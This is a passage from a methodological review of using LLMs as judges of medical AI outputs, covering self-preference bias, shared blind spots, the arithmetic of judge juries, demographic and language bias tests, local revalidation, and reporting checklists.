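These differences don't isolate self-preference, because the calculation doesn't remove general leniency. A judge whose pass rate was 10 points higher for every model's answers would also score +10 on its own. Physicians had labelled the same answers, so the team could have checked how many of the extra passes were mistakes. On factual questions, there is also a simpler explanation than favouritism. A model that has learned a wrong fact includes it in its answer and then accepts it when grading.

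*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* controls for judges' general leniency. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply to each. The same four models then judged whether each of the 200 replies dealt appropriately with the missing information, for example by asking a question. The table gives the share of replies each judge approved.

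| Model that wrote the reply | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | 72% |

GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average, a gap of 16 points. GPT-5.5 was also about 5 points more lenient than the other judges towards the other models' replies, and subtracting this leaves about 11 points. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude. Grok approved fewer of its own replies than the other judges did, but its figure is positive because it was even stricter, relative to those judges, with the other models' replies.

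With four judges and four models, there are 24 ways to assign each judge a different model as its "own". The real assignment produced the largest effect of the 24, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with four models. The effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant. Each company supplied only one model, so the result could equally reflect a preference for a familiar writing style or for models from the judge's own company.

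The effect was large enough to change the models' ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, which placed it second of the four models. The other three judges rated 30% of its replies overconfident, which placed it third. Dropping any one judge from the full panel never changed the ranking, so the problem was using GPT-5.5 as the only judge of its own replies.

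Detailed rubrics don't fully prevent self-preference, which can still shift HealthBench scores significantly, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Judges were especially likely to overrate their own answers on criteria describing what an answer should not do. This is worrying for safety checks, which consist mostly of such criteria. Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers or those of other Llama models.

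The clearest negative result on self-preference comes from a South African study by Rouillard and colleagues, in which a jury of three models scored more than 3,000 diagnoses by ten models from four companies. On a scale from 1 to 5, a jury model scored diagnoses from its own company at most 0.041 points higher on average (95% interval 0 to 0.082). The analysis adjusted for the case and the judge, but apparently not for the quality of each diagnosing model. This could have hidden a small preference if the best diagnoses came from the fourth company, which had no model on the jury.

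The task probably explains much of the difference from the other studies. The South African jury had the specialists' diagnosis as an answer key, which left little room for subjective grading. In the missing-information study, the judges had no answer key and had to decide how much uncertainty a reply should express. A reference answer may therefore reduce self-preference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

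### A preference for AI-written text

Some results that look like self-preference fit better with a general preference for AI prose. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026) compared the care team's replies to 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at Mayo Clinic with replies from a bot based on GPT-4. Clinicians who didn't know the source of the replies rated the care team's higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot's higher only for empathy.

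Four LLMs graded the same replies on the same four criteria, for a total of up to 20 points. GPT-4o gave the bot an average of 17.70 and the care team an average of 15.83, a gap of 1.87 points. The gap was 1.91 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.93 for Llama 3.1, neither of which is related to GPT-4.

The figures in Hao and colleagues' study don't support their suggestion that GPT-4 recognised and favoured its own writing. They state that GPT-4 preferred the bot, but the averages they print are 17.7 for the bot and 19.45 for the care team. If they swapped the two numbers by accident, GPT-4 favoured the bot by 1.75 points, the smallest gap of the four. Either way, GPT-4 favoured its own writing no more than the unrelated models did.

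Pakull and colleagues similarly conclude that self-recognition was not the main reason LLM judges preferred the AI discharge summaries in Essen. They conclude that judges reward surface features typical of LLM text, whoever wrote it. Qwen3-235B Instruct had written the AI summaries and was also one of the six judges. All six leaned towards the AI summaries, but Qwen3-235B Instruct did so least.

The measure behind this conclusion may confound position bias with a preference for AI text. The team counted how often a judge switched its vote when the order of the two summaries was reversed, and in which direction. MedGemma switched from the human-written summary to the AI one on 32% of pairs and in the other direction on only 2%. If the count starts from the human-first order, as the accuracy figures suggest, a judge that always picks the first summary would switch "towards the AI" on every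 pair, even with no preference for AI text. MedGemma was also the judge most affected by order, so its 32% may mostly reflect position bias.

The judges' overall choices are better evidence. The judge gpt-oss-120b, for which the order made little net difference, chose the AI summary in 34% of verdicts, compared with 7% for the clinicians. Even this gap may exaggerate the preference, because the clinicians chose the human-written summary so often that almost any random error by the judge favours the AI. A judge that copied the clinicians half the time and chose at random otherwise would pick the AI summary in about 29% of verdicts. Pairs that clinicians consider equally good would make a fairer test.

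#### Clinicians have preferences too

In the Rwandan study, Williams and colleagues calculated how much the odds of a higher score rose when an answer came from the rater's own group (other people for clinicians, the same model family for LLM judges). The last column is again calculated as if the chance of a higher score would otherwise have been 50%.

| Rater | Odds ratio | Chance of the higher score |
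|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.65 | 73% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.66 | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.05 | 51% |
| MedGemma | 0.79 | 44% |

The table has no row for Claude because no Claude model wrote any of the answers.

A high score for one's own group doesn't prove bias, in people or in models. Williams and colleagues describe the clinicians' bias as the most severe, but Rwandan clinicians may have written answers that suited Rwandan health workers better. Gemini's odds ratio may likewise reflect good answers rather than bias.

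If clinicians do favour human writing, though, a neutral judge would appear to favour AI writing when a team compares its ratings with theirs. Hiding the author's name may not prevent this. In Essen, the clinicians agreed almost perfectly (an AC1 of 0.93) on a criterion labelled "human-written", which suggests that they could tell the two kinds of summary apart by style. A team could reduce the problem by rewriting every text in one house style before anyone rates it.

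### Shared blind spots

Even a judge with no preference for any writer or style can miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it. Li and colleagues consider this the most dangerous weakness of current practice. Their argument has four premises:

1. A judge and a graded system from the same family learned from much the same data.
2. They therefore have some of the same gaps in their knowledge.
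3. A judge passes errors that it doesn't recognise as errors.
4. Standard agreement statistics cannot distinguish an accurate verdict from shared ignorance, so validation does not reveal the problem.

They conclude that the errors most likely to harm patients are the ones that get through.

The first premise is plausible, and the overlap probably extends beyond model families, because AI companies train on much of the same public text. If a new guideline halves a drug's starting dose, no model trained before the change, by any company, will have learned the new dose. Li and colleagues recommend a judge from a different family, and panels from several families for riskier uses, but neither would catch the old dose here.

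The second and third premises hold when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, but not when it has the knowledge and fails to use it. A model may omit a drug interaction from a long summary but still identify it when prompted about interactions. A judge from the same family can therefore catch that kind of error.

The fourth premise is too strong. It is true when other LLMs supply the reference, and it is a fair criticism of the 13 studies in the review that involved no human expert. But if clinicians grade the outputs independently, they mark the old dose as wrong, the judge passes it, and the case counts as a missed error. Validation against clinicians fails to reveal a blind spot only if the clinicians share it, the test set contains no such case, or the report gives only an overall agreement figure that hides a few serious misses.

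#### Supplying what the judge lacks

A judge doesn't have to rely on its training. If the prompt includes a new guideline, the judge only has to compare the dose in the answer with the dose in the guideline. Li and colleagues recommend retrieving current guidelines for judges in moderate- and high-risk uses, but only 8 of the 49 studies used any form of retrieval.

This remedy works only if the search finds the guideline that applies to this patient, the guideline is correct, and the judge follows it even when it conflicts with the judge's training. Even then, retrieval can't supply facts about the patient that nobody recorded.

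A team could measure how much a reference helps by having the same judge grade the same outputs with and without it, then counting how many clinician-identified errors the judge misses each time. If the judge misses more errors in outputs from its own model family than in those from other families, but only when it grades without the reference, the likely cause is a gap in knowledge that it shares with the related models.

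Some evidence suggests that judges from different companies share blind spots. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the author sorted the shortened conversations by whether the deleted text was needed for a safe answer. The four judges, each from a different company, were unanimous on 88% of replies when the text was needed and 65% when the question was still answerable. But their approval rate exceeded the human panel's by 27 points in the first group and 14 points in the second, so the judges agreed with one another more in the group where they differed more from the humans. The sample was small and the author was one of the three panel members, so the result needs repeating.

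### The arithmetic of juries

A jury combines the verdicts of several LLM judges by vote or average, in the hope that the others will correct one judge's mistake. Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 15% of outputs and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if exactly two judges are wrong or if all three are. If their errors are independent, the probability is

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.057 + 0.003 ≈ 0.06.

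If the three judges' errors were independent, the jury would be wrong on 6% of outputs instead of 15%. Independence means that one judge's mistake makes the others no more likely to be wrong on the same output. But a rare disease or a misleading sentence can easily fool all three.

MedJUDGE assumes a correlation of 0.6 between judges' errors. In the simplest model of this, the three judges act as one on 60% of outputs and err independently on the other 40%. The majority is then wrong with probability

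0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.06 ≈ 0.11.

The benefit can be smaller still. In a study outside healthcare of what happens when a new judge replaces an old one, Yang and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, in which every judge is more likely to be wrong on the harder outputs. With the same 15% error rate and correlation of 0.6, the majority of three judges would be wrong 14% of the time under this model, so the two extra judges would remove only about one error in seventeen. The model predicted the accuracy of juries in their data to within 2 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points.

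The least useful jury is one model asked repeatedly. Yang and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five verdicts instead of one raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. One likely reason is that all the jurors received the same prompt, so a flaw in it could mislead them all.

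#### Where the 0.6 comes from

MedJUDGE's correlation of 0.6 is based on a 60% rate of shared errors, which is a different quantity. If the rate means that one judge is wrong on 60% of the outputs that another judge gets wrong, then both are wrong on 0.6 × 0.15 = 9% of outputs. The correlation is then

(0.09 − 0.15²) / (0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53.

That is fairly close to 0.6, but the gap would be much larger if the judges made more errors. The rate might instead mean that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In that case, it doesn't measure how often they are wrong together. On a pass-or-fail question, two wrong judges always give the same wrong verdict, even if their errors are independent. A hospital planning a jury should therefore calculate the correlation from its own judges' errors on clinician-labelled outputs.

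#### Judges in sequence

Some systems use judges one after another, for example to check facts, then safety, then tone. If three judges each err 15% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that at least one errs is 1 − 0.85³, or about 0.39. Li and colleagues state that correlation raises this probability, but under their formula it falls to about 0.19 when the correlation is 0.6.

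The statement contradicts the formula, which has the correct direction. Correlated errors tend to fall on the same outputs, so more outputs have no errors. The simple model above also gives a figure of about 0.24, which is lower than the figure under independence.

Correlated errors also make a sequence of judges less safe. Suppose any of the three judges can block a harmful message, and each misses 15% of them. A harmful message then reaches the patient only if all three miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens to 0.15³, or about 0.3%, of harmful messages. With a correlation of 0.6, the simple model gives about 9%, so correlation removes most of the protection the extra judges would otherwise add.

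### How juries have performed

Clinical juries have brought small gains at best. In Rwanda, Williams and colleagues tested three ways of averaging their five judges. The plain average matched the clinicians on 1 of 11 criteria, and three of the judges did better alone. The best weighted average gave 45% of the weight to Claude-4.1-Opus, 38% to Gemini-2.5-Pro and 16% to MedGemma. It matched the clinicians on five criteria, compared with four for Claude alone.

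That one extra criterion is probably an overestimate, because the team chose the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores that it then used to assess the jury. No choice of weights could have helped on the demographic bias criterion, because virtually every judge gave every answer full marks.

MedQADE gave juries an even better chance by trying all 64 combinations of one, three, five or seven judges from a pool of seven and keeping the best. The best jury had five members and a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Gemini 3 Flash alone had higher percent agreement than every jury.

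In the Essen study, a majority vote of gpt-oss-120b, Magistral Small and Qwen3-235B Instruct brought no measurable gain in agreement with clinicians that would justify the cost of running three models. The jury's scores varied less between runs than those of gpt-oss-120b alone, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points instead of 0.29.

The South African results show how strongly serious errors can overlap. Of the diagnoses that specialists considered dangerous, o3 gave far too safe a rating to 3.2%, Claude Opus 4.1 to 5.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 7.4%. The jury's average rating was far too safe for 4.2%, slightly worse than o3 alone. If the three models had erred independently at these rates, at least two would have been expected to make this error on the same diagnosis less than once in the whole set, but it happened five times. A shared gap in their training could explain this, but so could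 a fact missing from the prompt, such as the patient's age, which would handicap any juror.

The missing-information study compared several voting rules with two clinicians on 50 replies. The table gives Cohen's kappa with each clinician.

| Rule for approving a reply | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone approves | 0.26 | 0.40 |
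| Grok 4.3 alone approves | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of four judges approve | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three of four approve | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four approve | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Adding judges did not reliably bring the verdicts closer to either clinician's. Requiring all four judges to approve seemed to produce good agreement with the stricter clinician, but mainly because the rule makes the jury stricter. It agreed with the more lenient clinician no better than GPT-5.5 alone did. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so these figures don't establish which rule is best.

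Even among the 31 replies that all four judges approved, the stricter clinician rejected 8 and the more lenient one rejected 5.

A second checker helps most when it makes different errors from the first. In Ghafouri's test of AI agents, the rule-based program caught most of the inserted errors that a majority of the six LLM judges had missed. The program contained far less medical knowledge than any of the judges, but its verdicts didn't depend on how plausible an agent's actions looked.

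## Patient groups, languages and local practice

An LLM judge can agree well with clinicians on average and still be unfair to some patients. The term "demographic bias" can refer to two different faults. In unequal scoring, the judge gives the same answer a different score because the patient's race, sex or income has changed. In missed bias, the judge gives a good score to an answer that treats a patient worse because of who they are.

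| | Test for unequal scoring | Test for missed bias |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The answer | The patient |
| What the team changes | The patient's identity | The answer, from a fair version to a biased one |
| What a good judge's score does | Stays the same, unless identity matters clinically | Falls |

A judge needs both tests, because one that never changes its score would pass the first and fail the second.

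### The same answer for two patients

Suppose a team has 40 questions from patients with chest pain, each with an answer that correctly tells the patient to call an ambulance. It makes two versions of every question, one from a Black man and one from a White man of the same age, and changes nothing else. The judge scores the answer to each version five times on a scale from 1 to 5. For each question, the team averages the five scores and subtracts the White patient's average from the Black patient's. If the 40 differences have a mean of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.40, then

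standard error = 0.40 / √40 ≈ 0.063

95% interval = −0.15 ± 2.02 × 0.063, or about −0.28 to −0.02.

The interval excludes zero, so the judge appears to score the same answers lower for Black patients. If the team had set a tolerance of 0.2 points in advance, it could not call the difference negligible, because the interval extends beyond −0.2.

Pairing makes the test much more precise. If the team had compared 40 questions from Black patients with 40 different questions from White patients, and scores had a standard deviation of 1 point within each group, the interval around the same difference would run from about −0.6 to 0.3.

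Whether a higher or lower score is harmful depends on the answer. If the answer wrongly tells the patient to rest at home, a higher score for Black patients is harmful because it means the judge penalizes bad advice less when it is given to them. The team should therefore test good and bad answers separately, since lower scores on good answers and higher scores on bad ones could cancel out in a combined average.

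The best template for such a test is an audit of AI systems that assess pain, not of judges. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave 17 models the same cases with eight patient identities, using the same random seed for each pair where the provider allowed it. The unit of analysis was the case, not the single response. The first set had only six cases, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.031, too high to remain significant after correction for seven comparisons. Most of the evidence therefore came from a second set of 50 cases. None of the 1,386 comparisons in this set was significant after correction. Ratings of pain severity were equivalent to within one point out of 10, but differences in opioid decisions were estimated less precisely.

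They also signalled identity either by stating race and sex or by giving only a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that an audit using a single kind of cue would contradict the majority of cues in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. A judge's scores may therefore be unaffected by the word "Black" but still change in response to a name or a dialect.

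#### Why counting changed verdicts is not enough

For pass-or-fail judges, teams often report the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the patient's identity changes. Some of those verdicts would have changed even if the same case had been rerun with nothing altered. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that a clinical AI agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs on identical cases. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

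They also show that a real effect barely raises the flip rate. Suppose a judge passes an answer 70% of the time for a White patient and 60% of the time for a Black patient. The expected flip rate between the two is

0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.46.

Two runs on the same patient would disagree 42% of the time if the patient is White and 48% if the patient is Black, an average of 45%. Changing the patient's race would flip the verdict 46% of the time, only one percentage point more, because the bias adds just the square of the 10-point difference in pass rates (0.10² = 0.01). A flip rate close to the normal variation is therefore not evidence that the judge is fair. To detect the bias, the team has to count how many verdicts change in each direction.

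### When the scores ought to differ

Sometimes the patient's identity should change the score. Suppose a 28-year-old has sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and an AI system recommends an urgent CT scan of the lungs without asking about pregnancy. The answer may be acceptable for a man but is incomplete for a woman. If clinicians give it 4.5 for the man and 3.0 for the woman, the expected difference is −1.5. A judge that gives 4.4 and 4.2 has a difference of only −0.2, which looks almost perfectly fair, but it has largely missed the problem. The relevant measure is the judge's difference minus the clinicians' difference:

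−0.2 − (−1.5) = 1.3 points.

Income can matter too, because a treatment plan that the patient cannot afford is a worse plan.

The team has to decide which differences are justified before it runs the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues specified in advance which combinations of patient characteristic and clinical task could justify a difference, and in which direction, and excluded those combinations from claims about bias. This is sensible for a bias audit, but a judge's validation should keep those combinations and compare the judge with clinicians on them, to test whether the judge uses relevant facts about the patient.

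Clinicians' expectations also need a medical justification, such as a guideline, because clinicians can be biased. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Participants with these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower. Models also reproduce stereotypes about heart disease. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of 15 conditions when it wrote simulated patients. A judge that associates heart disease with men might too readily accept an answer that dismisses a woman's chest pain.

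### Catching a biased answer

To test whether a judge misses bias, a team can write a fair and a biased answer for the same patient. The biased answer might attribute a woman's chest pain to anxiety without evidence. Clinicians confirm which answers are biased, and the team reports the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

Some bias can't be detected from a single answer. Advice to see a doctor tomorrow may be defensible on its own, but not if the system tells otherwise identical patients of another race to go to hospital now. To detect this, the team has to either show the judge both answers together or compare many answers across groups.

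The rubric also needs criteria for bias. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, criticises HealthBench for lacking criteria on health equity. A judge could apply a rubric without such criteria perfectly and still not assess whether an answer was fair.

Biased answers are uncommon in ordinary use, so questions designed to provoke bias help reveal them. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of answers to questions mostly designed to provoke it, and physicians found bias in 14.1% of the same answers. For ordinary health questions, the health equity experts found bias in 3.0% of answers. Physicians and health equity experts differed more on particular types of bias, such as insufficient inclusivity, so a reference panel should include both.

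In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 tagged stigmatising passages in 100 examples of model reasoning, and two clinical experts marked tags that were wrong or missing. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Claude on the first 30 examples, mainly because it missed more passages. The experts saw Claude's tags while they worked, so anchoring may have led them to overlook some passages that Claude missed.

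### Perfect marks in Rwanda

In the Rwandan study, virtually all the LLM judges gave perfect marks for "Potential for Demographic Bias", although local clinicians had marked some responses down. This is the clearest sign that the judges miss bias. Williams and colleagues conclude that LLMs cannot recognise biased output.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because clinicians and judges may have read the criterion differently. Its title suggests that a high score means a lot of bias, but its question is about the extent to which the response avoids bias, so a high score should mean little bias. A clinician who went by the title could have given a fair answer a low score. The discussions between clinicians should have caught many such mistakes, except where both raters made the same one. The judges also received four examples of human scores, which may have made the direction of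 the scale clearer.

The clinicians and the judges may also have applied different definitions of bias. The question lists socioeconomic status along with age, gender, race and ethnicity. A Rwandan clinician might mark down advice that a poor rural family could not follow, while a judge might mark down only prejudiced statements. Not all of the judges' marks for understanding of the local context were near-perfect, so they may have counted some of the same problems under that criterion instead.

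A follow-up could ask clinicians and LLM judges to quote the biased passage and name the group it disadvantages. It could also split the criterion into prejudiced statements, worse care for one group, and advice that poorer patients cannot follow.

### Demographic tests that used several judges

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (November 2025), Liu, Qiu and colleagues generated mental health questions that varied the patient's race, gender, medical history and writing style. Three models produced about 29,000 answers. Three small LLM judges then labelled whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting lab tests or seeing a specialist.

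The judges agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, with an average kappa of 0.118. The Llama and OLMo judges gave the same label for tests and specialists on 97.6% of answers, but kappa was zero because nearly all the labels were "no". The choice of judge could also reverse a conclusion. On the same answers, OLMo's labels showed that questions with few details led to more advice to see a clinician than detailed questions did, while Qwen's labels showed the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant.

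The treatment labels did not differ significantly by gender or race. This doesn't show that the judges score patients equally, because the answers changed along with the patients, so any effect could have come from the answering model or the judge. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing their agreement, which would expose fragile results like the one on writing style. But only clinician labels, which the study lacked, could show whether OLMo or Qwen was right.

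In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to rate the empathy of messages about a diagnosis. GPT-4o gave higher scores to messages for children and older adults than to those for middle-aged patients, but Claude's scores for the same messages did not differ significantly by age. Either judge could be wrong, because the messages and diagnoses also varied with age, so the messages' actual empathy may have varied too.

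Newer work still mostly tests the systems that judges grade rather than the judges themselves. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added demographic descriptions to exam cases and found that 20.3% of 5,400 answers changed, but they relied on automated judgments without clinician validation. *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* tested models as graders and found no significant difference between answers attributed to a "female doctor" and a "male doctor". This result is reassuring about bias based on the doctor's gender but doesn't cover bias based on the patient's. Li and colleagues call for tests of clinical judges by race, gender, socioeconomic status and location, and the paired design would be an easy way to start.

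### Changing the language

Most of the judges in the Rwandan study gave scores further from the clinicians' when they graded in Kinyarwanda instead of English. The average gap on the five-point scale grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5, 0.10 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.05 for Claude-4.1-Opus, though Gemini's increase was uncertain (95% interval −0.05 to 0.26). The gap shrank by 0.13 points for GPT-OSS. MedGemma and Gemini became more lenient and the other three became harsher, so no single correction for Kinyarwanda would work. The scores of a jury with equal weights hardly changed, probably because these shifts cancelled out, but the jury had matched the clinicians on only one criterion in the first place.

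These shifts may not come from language alone. The analysis compared 412 items in English with 108 different items in Kinyarwanda, and one of the answering models could not write Kinyarwanda, so the mix of answers changed too.

Studies outside healthcare isolate the effect of language better by translating the same content. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges' average scores for identical content differed across languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew received the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. A hospital that applied one pass mark to all languages would therefore be stricter with answers in some languages than in others. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), most judges preferred an English answer to one in another language, whichever was correct. Judges also performed better in European languages than in Asian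 and African ones, especially on cultural and social topics.

### A correct verdict under the wrong country's rules

A judge that follows its rubric perfectly can still be wrong if the rubric comes from another health system. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 82% of HealthBench's conversations apply directly in Japan, but only 39% of its grading criteria do. An LLM made these classifications, so the figures are rough.

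*JHealthBench-L* compared a judge's verdicts under a machine-translated rubric with its verdicts under one that physicians had adapted to Japan, for example by changing the emergency number to 119 and replacing American blood pressure stages with Japanese ones. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded again. The ranking of 18 models stayed broadly similar, with a Kendall correlation of 0.82. A developer choosing a model might not notice the difference, but a hospital screening individual answers with the machine-translated rubric would penalise some good local advice.

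The same word can mean different things in different specialties. "Aggressive" usually describes a tumour in an oncology note but may describe the patient in a psychiatric one. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, trained a small model to detect stigmatising language in a New York hospital's obstetric notes. Its F1 score was 0.96 there, but below 0.70 on notes from several specialties at a Boston hospital. Both the hospital and the specialties changed, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the drop. The model was also a fine-tuned classifier, which may transfer less well than a prompted LLM judge.

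LLM judges sometimes transfer to new settings. The trade-press article *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries* describes a judge whose results held across several specialties and on a second summarisation task.

### What a local revalidation should sample

A local revalidation should use the outputs that the judge will actually grade, with ratings from clinicians who practise in that health system. The sample needs to include:

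- each language in use, including messages that patients wrote themselves, with their spelling mistakes and slang, because translated text is often tidier;
- each specialty, with extra cases where its standards or vocabulary differ from those in the original validation;
- cases that depend on local rules, such as which drugs are available or what insurance covers;
- harmful errors and biased answers in every language;
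- some answers in two languages, checked by bilingual clinicians, to separate the effect of language from differences in content.

#### Why subgroups need more cases

An overall result can be precise while the result for one group is too imprecise to be of much use. Suppose a judge catches 180 of 200 harmful errors, a sensitivity of 90% with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. If 20 of those errors are in Kinyarwanda answers and the judge catches 18, its sensitivity in that language is also 90%, but the interval is about 70% to 97%. The judge could be missing 30% of the harmful errors in Kinyarwanda.

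Comparing two groups takes even more cases. If a team splits its sample into two equal groups, the interval for the difference between them is twice as wide as the interval for the overall average, so the team needs four times as many cases to reach the same precision. If one group makes up only 10% of the sample, the team needs about 11 times as many. Sampling more cases from the smaller group reduces the total needed, but the team then has to weight the results when it calculates an overall score.

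Merging small groups also helps. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), combined 36 specialties into eight broader groups because estimates for each specialty would have been based on too few cases. However, a good result for "surgery" could hide a bad one for transplant patients.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With seven independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30% even if the judge treats all groups equally. The team should choose the most important groups in advance and correct for the number of comparisons.

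The paired test needs far fewer cases because every question is used for both patients. With the spread in the chest-pain example, about 125 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points. But the paired test only measures unequal scoring. To learn how often the judge misses harmful errors in Kinyarwanda, the team still has to collect enough Kinyarwanda answers with such errors.

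## What a validation report should contain

Most published studies of LLM judges in healthcare leave out evidence readers need before trusting the judge. Li and colleagues' MedJUDGE review found no bias test in 36 of 49 studies (73.5%). Thirteen studies (26.5%) reported no human experts, and the rest had a median of three. No study tested whether the judge treated a life-threatening error as worse than a trivial one, or whether its performance stayed stable over time. About 40% of the studies did not publish their prompt.

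Some of these counts are uncertain. The review's supplement names 12 of the 13 studies without experts. It lists the number of experts as zero for five of them and as "not specified" for the other seven, so clinicians may have checked the judges in some of those seven studies without the papers reporting it.

The count for demographic fairness is also doubtful. Li and colleagues count one study, MedHELM, as having tested it, because MedHELM includes a benchmark on racial bias. But such a benchmark normally tests the models being graded, not the jury that grades them, and elsewhere in the paper they write that none of the 49 studies tested demographic fairness. So at most one study tested its judge for demographic fairness.

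Only one of the 49 systems, a tool that answers questions about genetics, had reached production. Twenty-one people took part in its validation, but the review's tables contain no agreement figure.

### Why a larger review gives different numbers

A different team, also led by a researcher named Li, reviewed 134 studies and recorded whether anyone had compared each study's judge with human experts, but didn't publish how many had. The team summarises percent agreement from 13 studies (median 0.83), Cohen's kappa from 10 (median 0.78) and correlation from 13 (median 0.69). The total can't be worked out from these counts, because the groups overlap and other studies used other measures. The medians also come only from teams that made the comparison and published it, so the typical judge may do worse.

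Even a published agreement figure can mislead if the report doesn't define the reference. One judge in the larger review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

The two reviews cover different samples because their searches differed. The MedJUDGE team searched six databases of journals and conference papers for broad terms such as "evaluation" and "reviewer", then added 16 studies by following citations. The larger review's search included preprint collections and ran a month longer, in a field that was growing fast. It required phrases such as "LLM-as-a-judge" or "GPT as judge" in the title or abstract, so it would miss a study that called its judge an "automated evaluator".

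The teams also classified the same things differently. The MedJUDGE team recorded prompt engineering in 15 of 49 studies (31%), and the other team recorded it in 132 of 134 (99%). Every LLM judge needs a prompt, so most of this gap must come from how the teams defined prompt engineering. Differences between the reviews' percentages are therefore poor evidence that practice has changed.

### What reporting checklists cover

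A reporting checklist sets out the details that a paper should include. Several now exist for medical studies of LLMs. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) presents a general checklist and describes four others. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) presents one for studies of medical summaries.

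| Checklist | Written for | Main coverage |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Studies that develop or evaluate medical LLMs | Separate modules for development and evaluation |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Studies of LLM accuracy in healthcare | Randomness, exact prompts, how the team accessed the model |
| DEAL | Medical LLM studies at two technical levels | One route for building a model, another for using an existing one |
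| CHART | Studies of health advice from chatbots | How the team questioned and prompted the chatbot |
| REFINE, 44 items | Medical studies of LLMs and other large general-purpose models | Model, prompt, randomness, data, evaluation of outputs, use in practice |
| MEDAI-LLM-SUMM, 24 items | Studies of LLM-written medical summaries | Clinical purpose, model choice, data, quality, safety, access to code and data |

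MEDAI-LLM-SUMM has two items on the judge, one on the LLM-as-judge approach in the part on model choice and one on LLM-judge assessment in the part on quality. Khoruzhaya and colleagues compared MEDAI-LLM-SUMM with six existing standards and concluded that it alone covers how to validate a judge. They did not review REFINE, MI-CLEAR-LLM or CHART, so the conclusion doesn't extend to those.

General checklists are still useful for a judge, because details such as the model version, prompt and randomness affect its verdicts as much as they affect any other LLM output. But a study with an LLM judge contains at least two models. A team that uses an LLM judge to compare two AI systems for writing discharge summaries could tick every item about models and prompts by describing those systems in full, while barely mentioning the judge. A simple remedy is to complete those items twice, once for the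 graded systems and once for the judge.

These checklists rest on expert consensus. For MEDAI-LLM-SUMM, a panel of 11 specialists had to agree unanimously on each item, which helped cut the list from 44 draft items to 24. REFINE required only 75% agreement on each item, and all 39 draft items met that threshold in the first round. Mese and colleagues acknowledge that imaging experts dominated the REFINE panel and that no outside users tried the checklist before its release. Such consensus is good evidence of what specialists want to read, but it doesn't show that using a checklist improves papers.

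### MedJUDGE's three risk tiers

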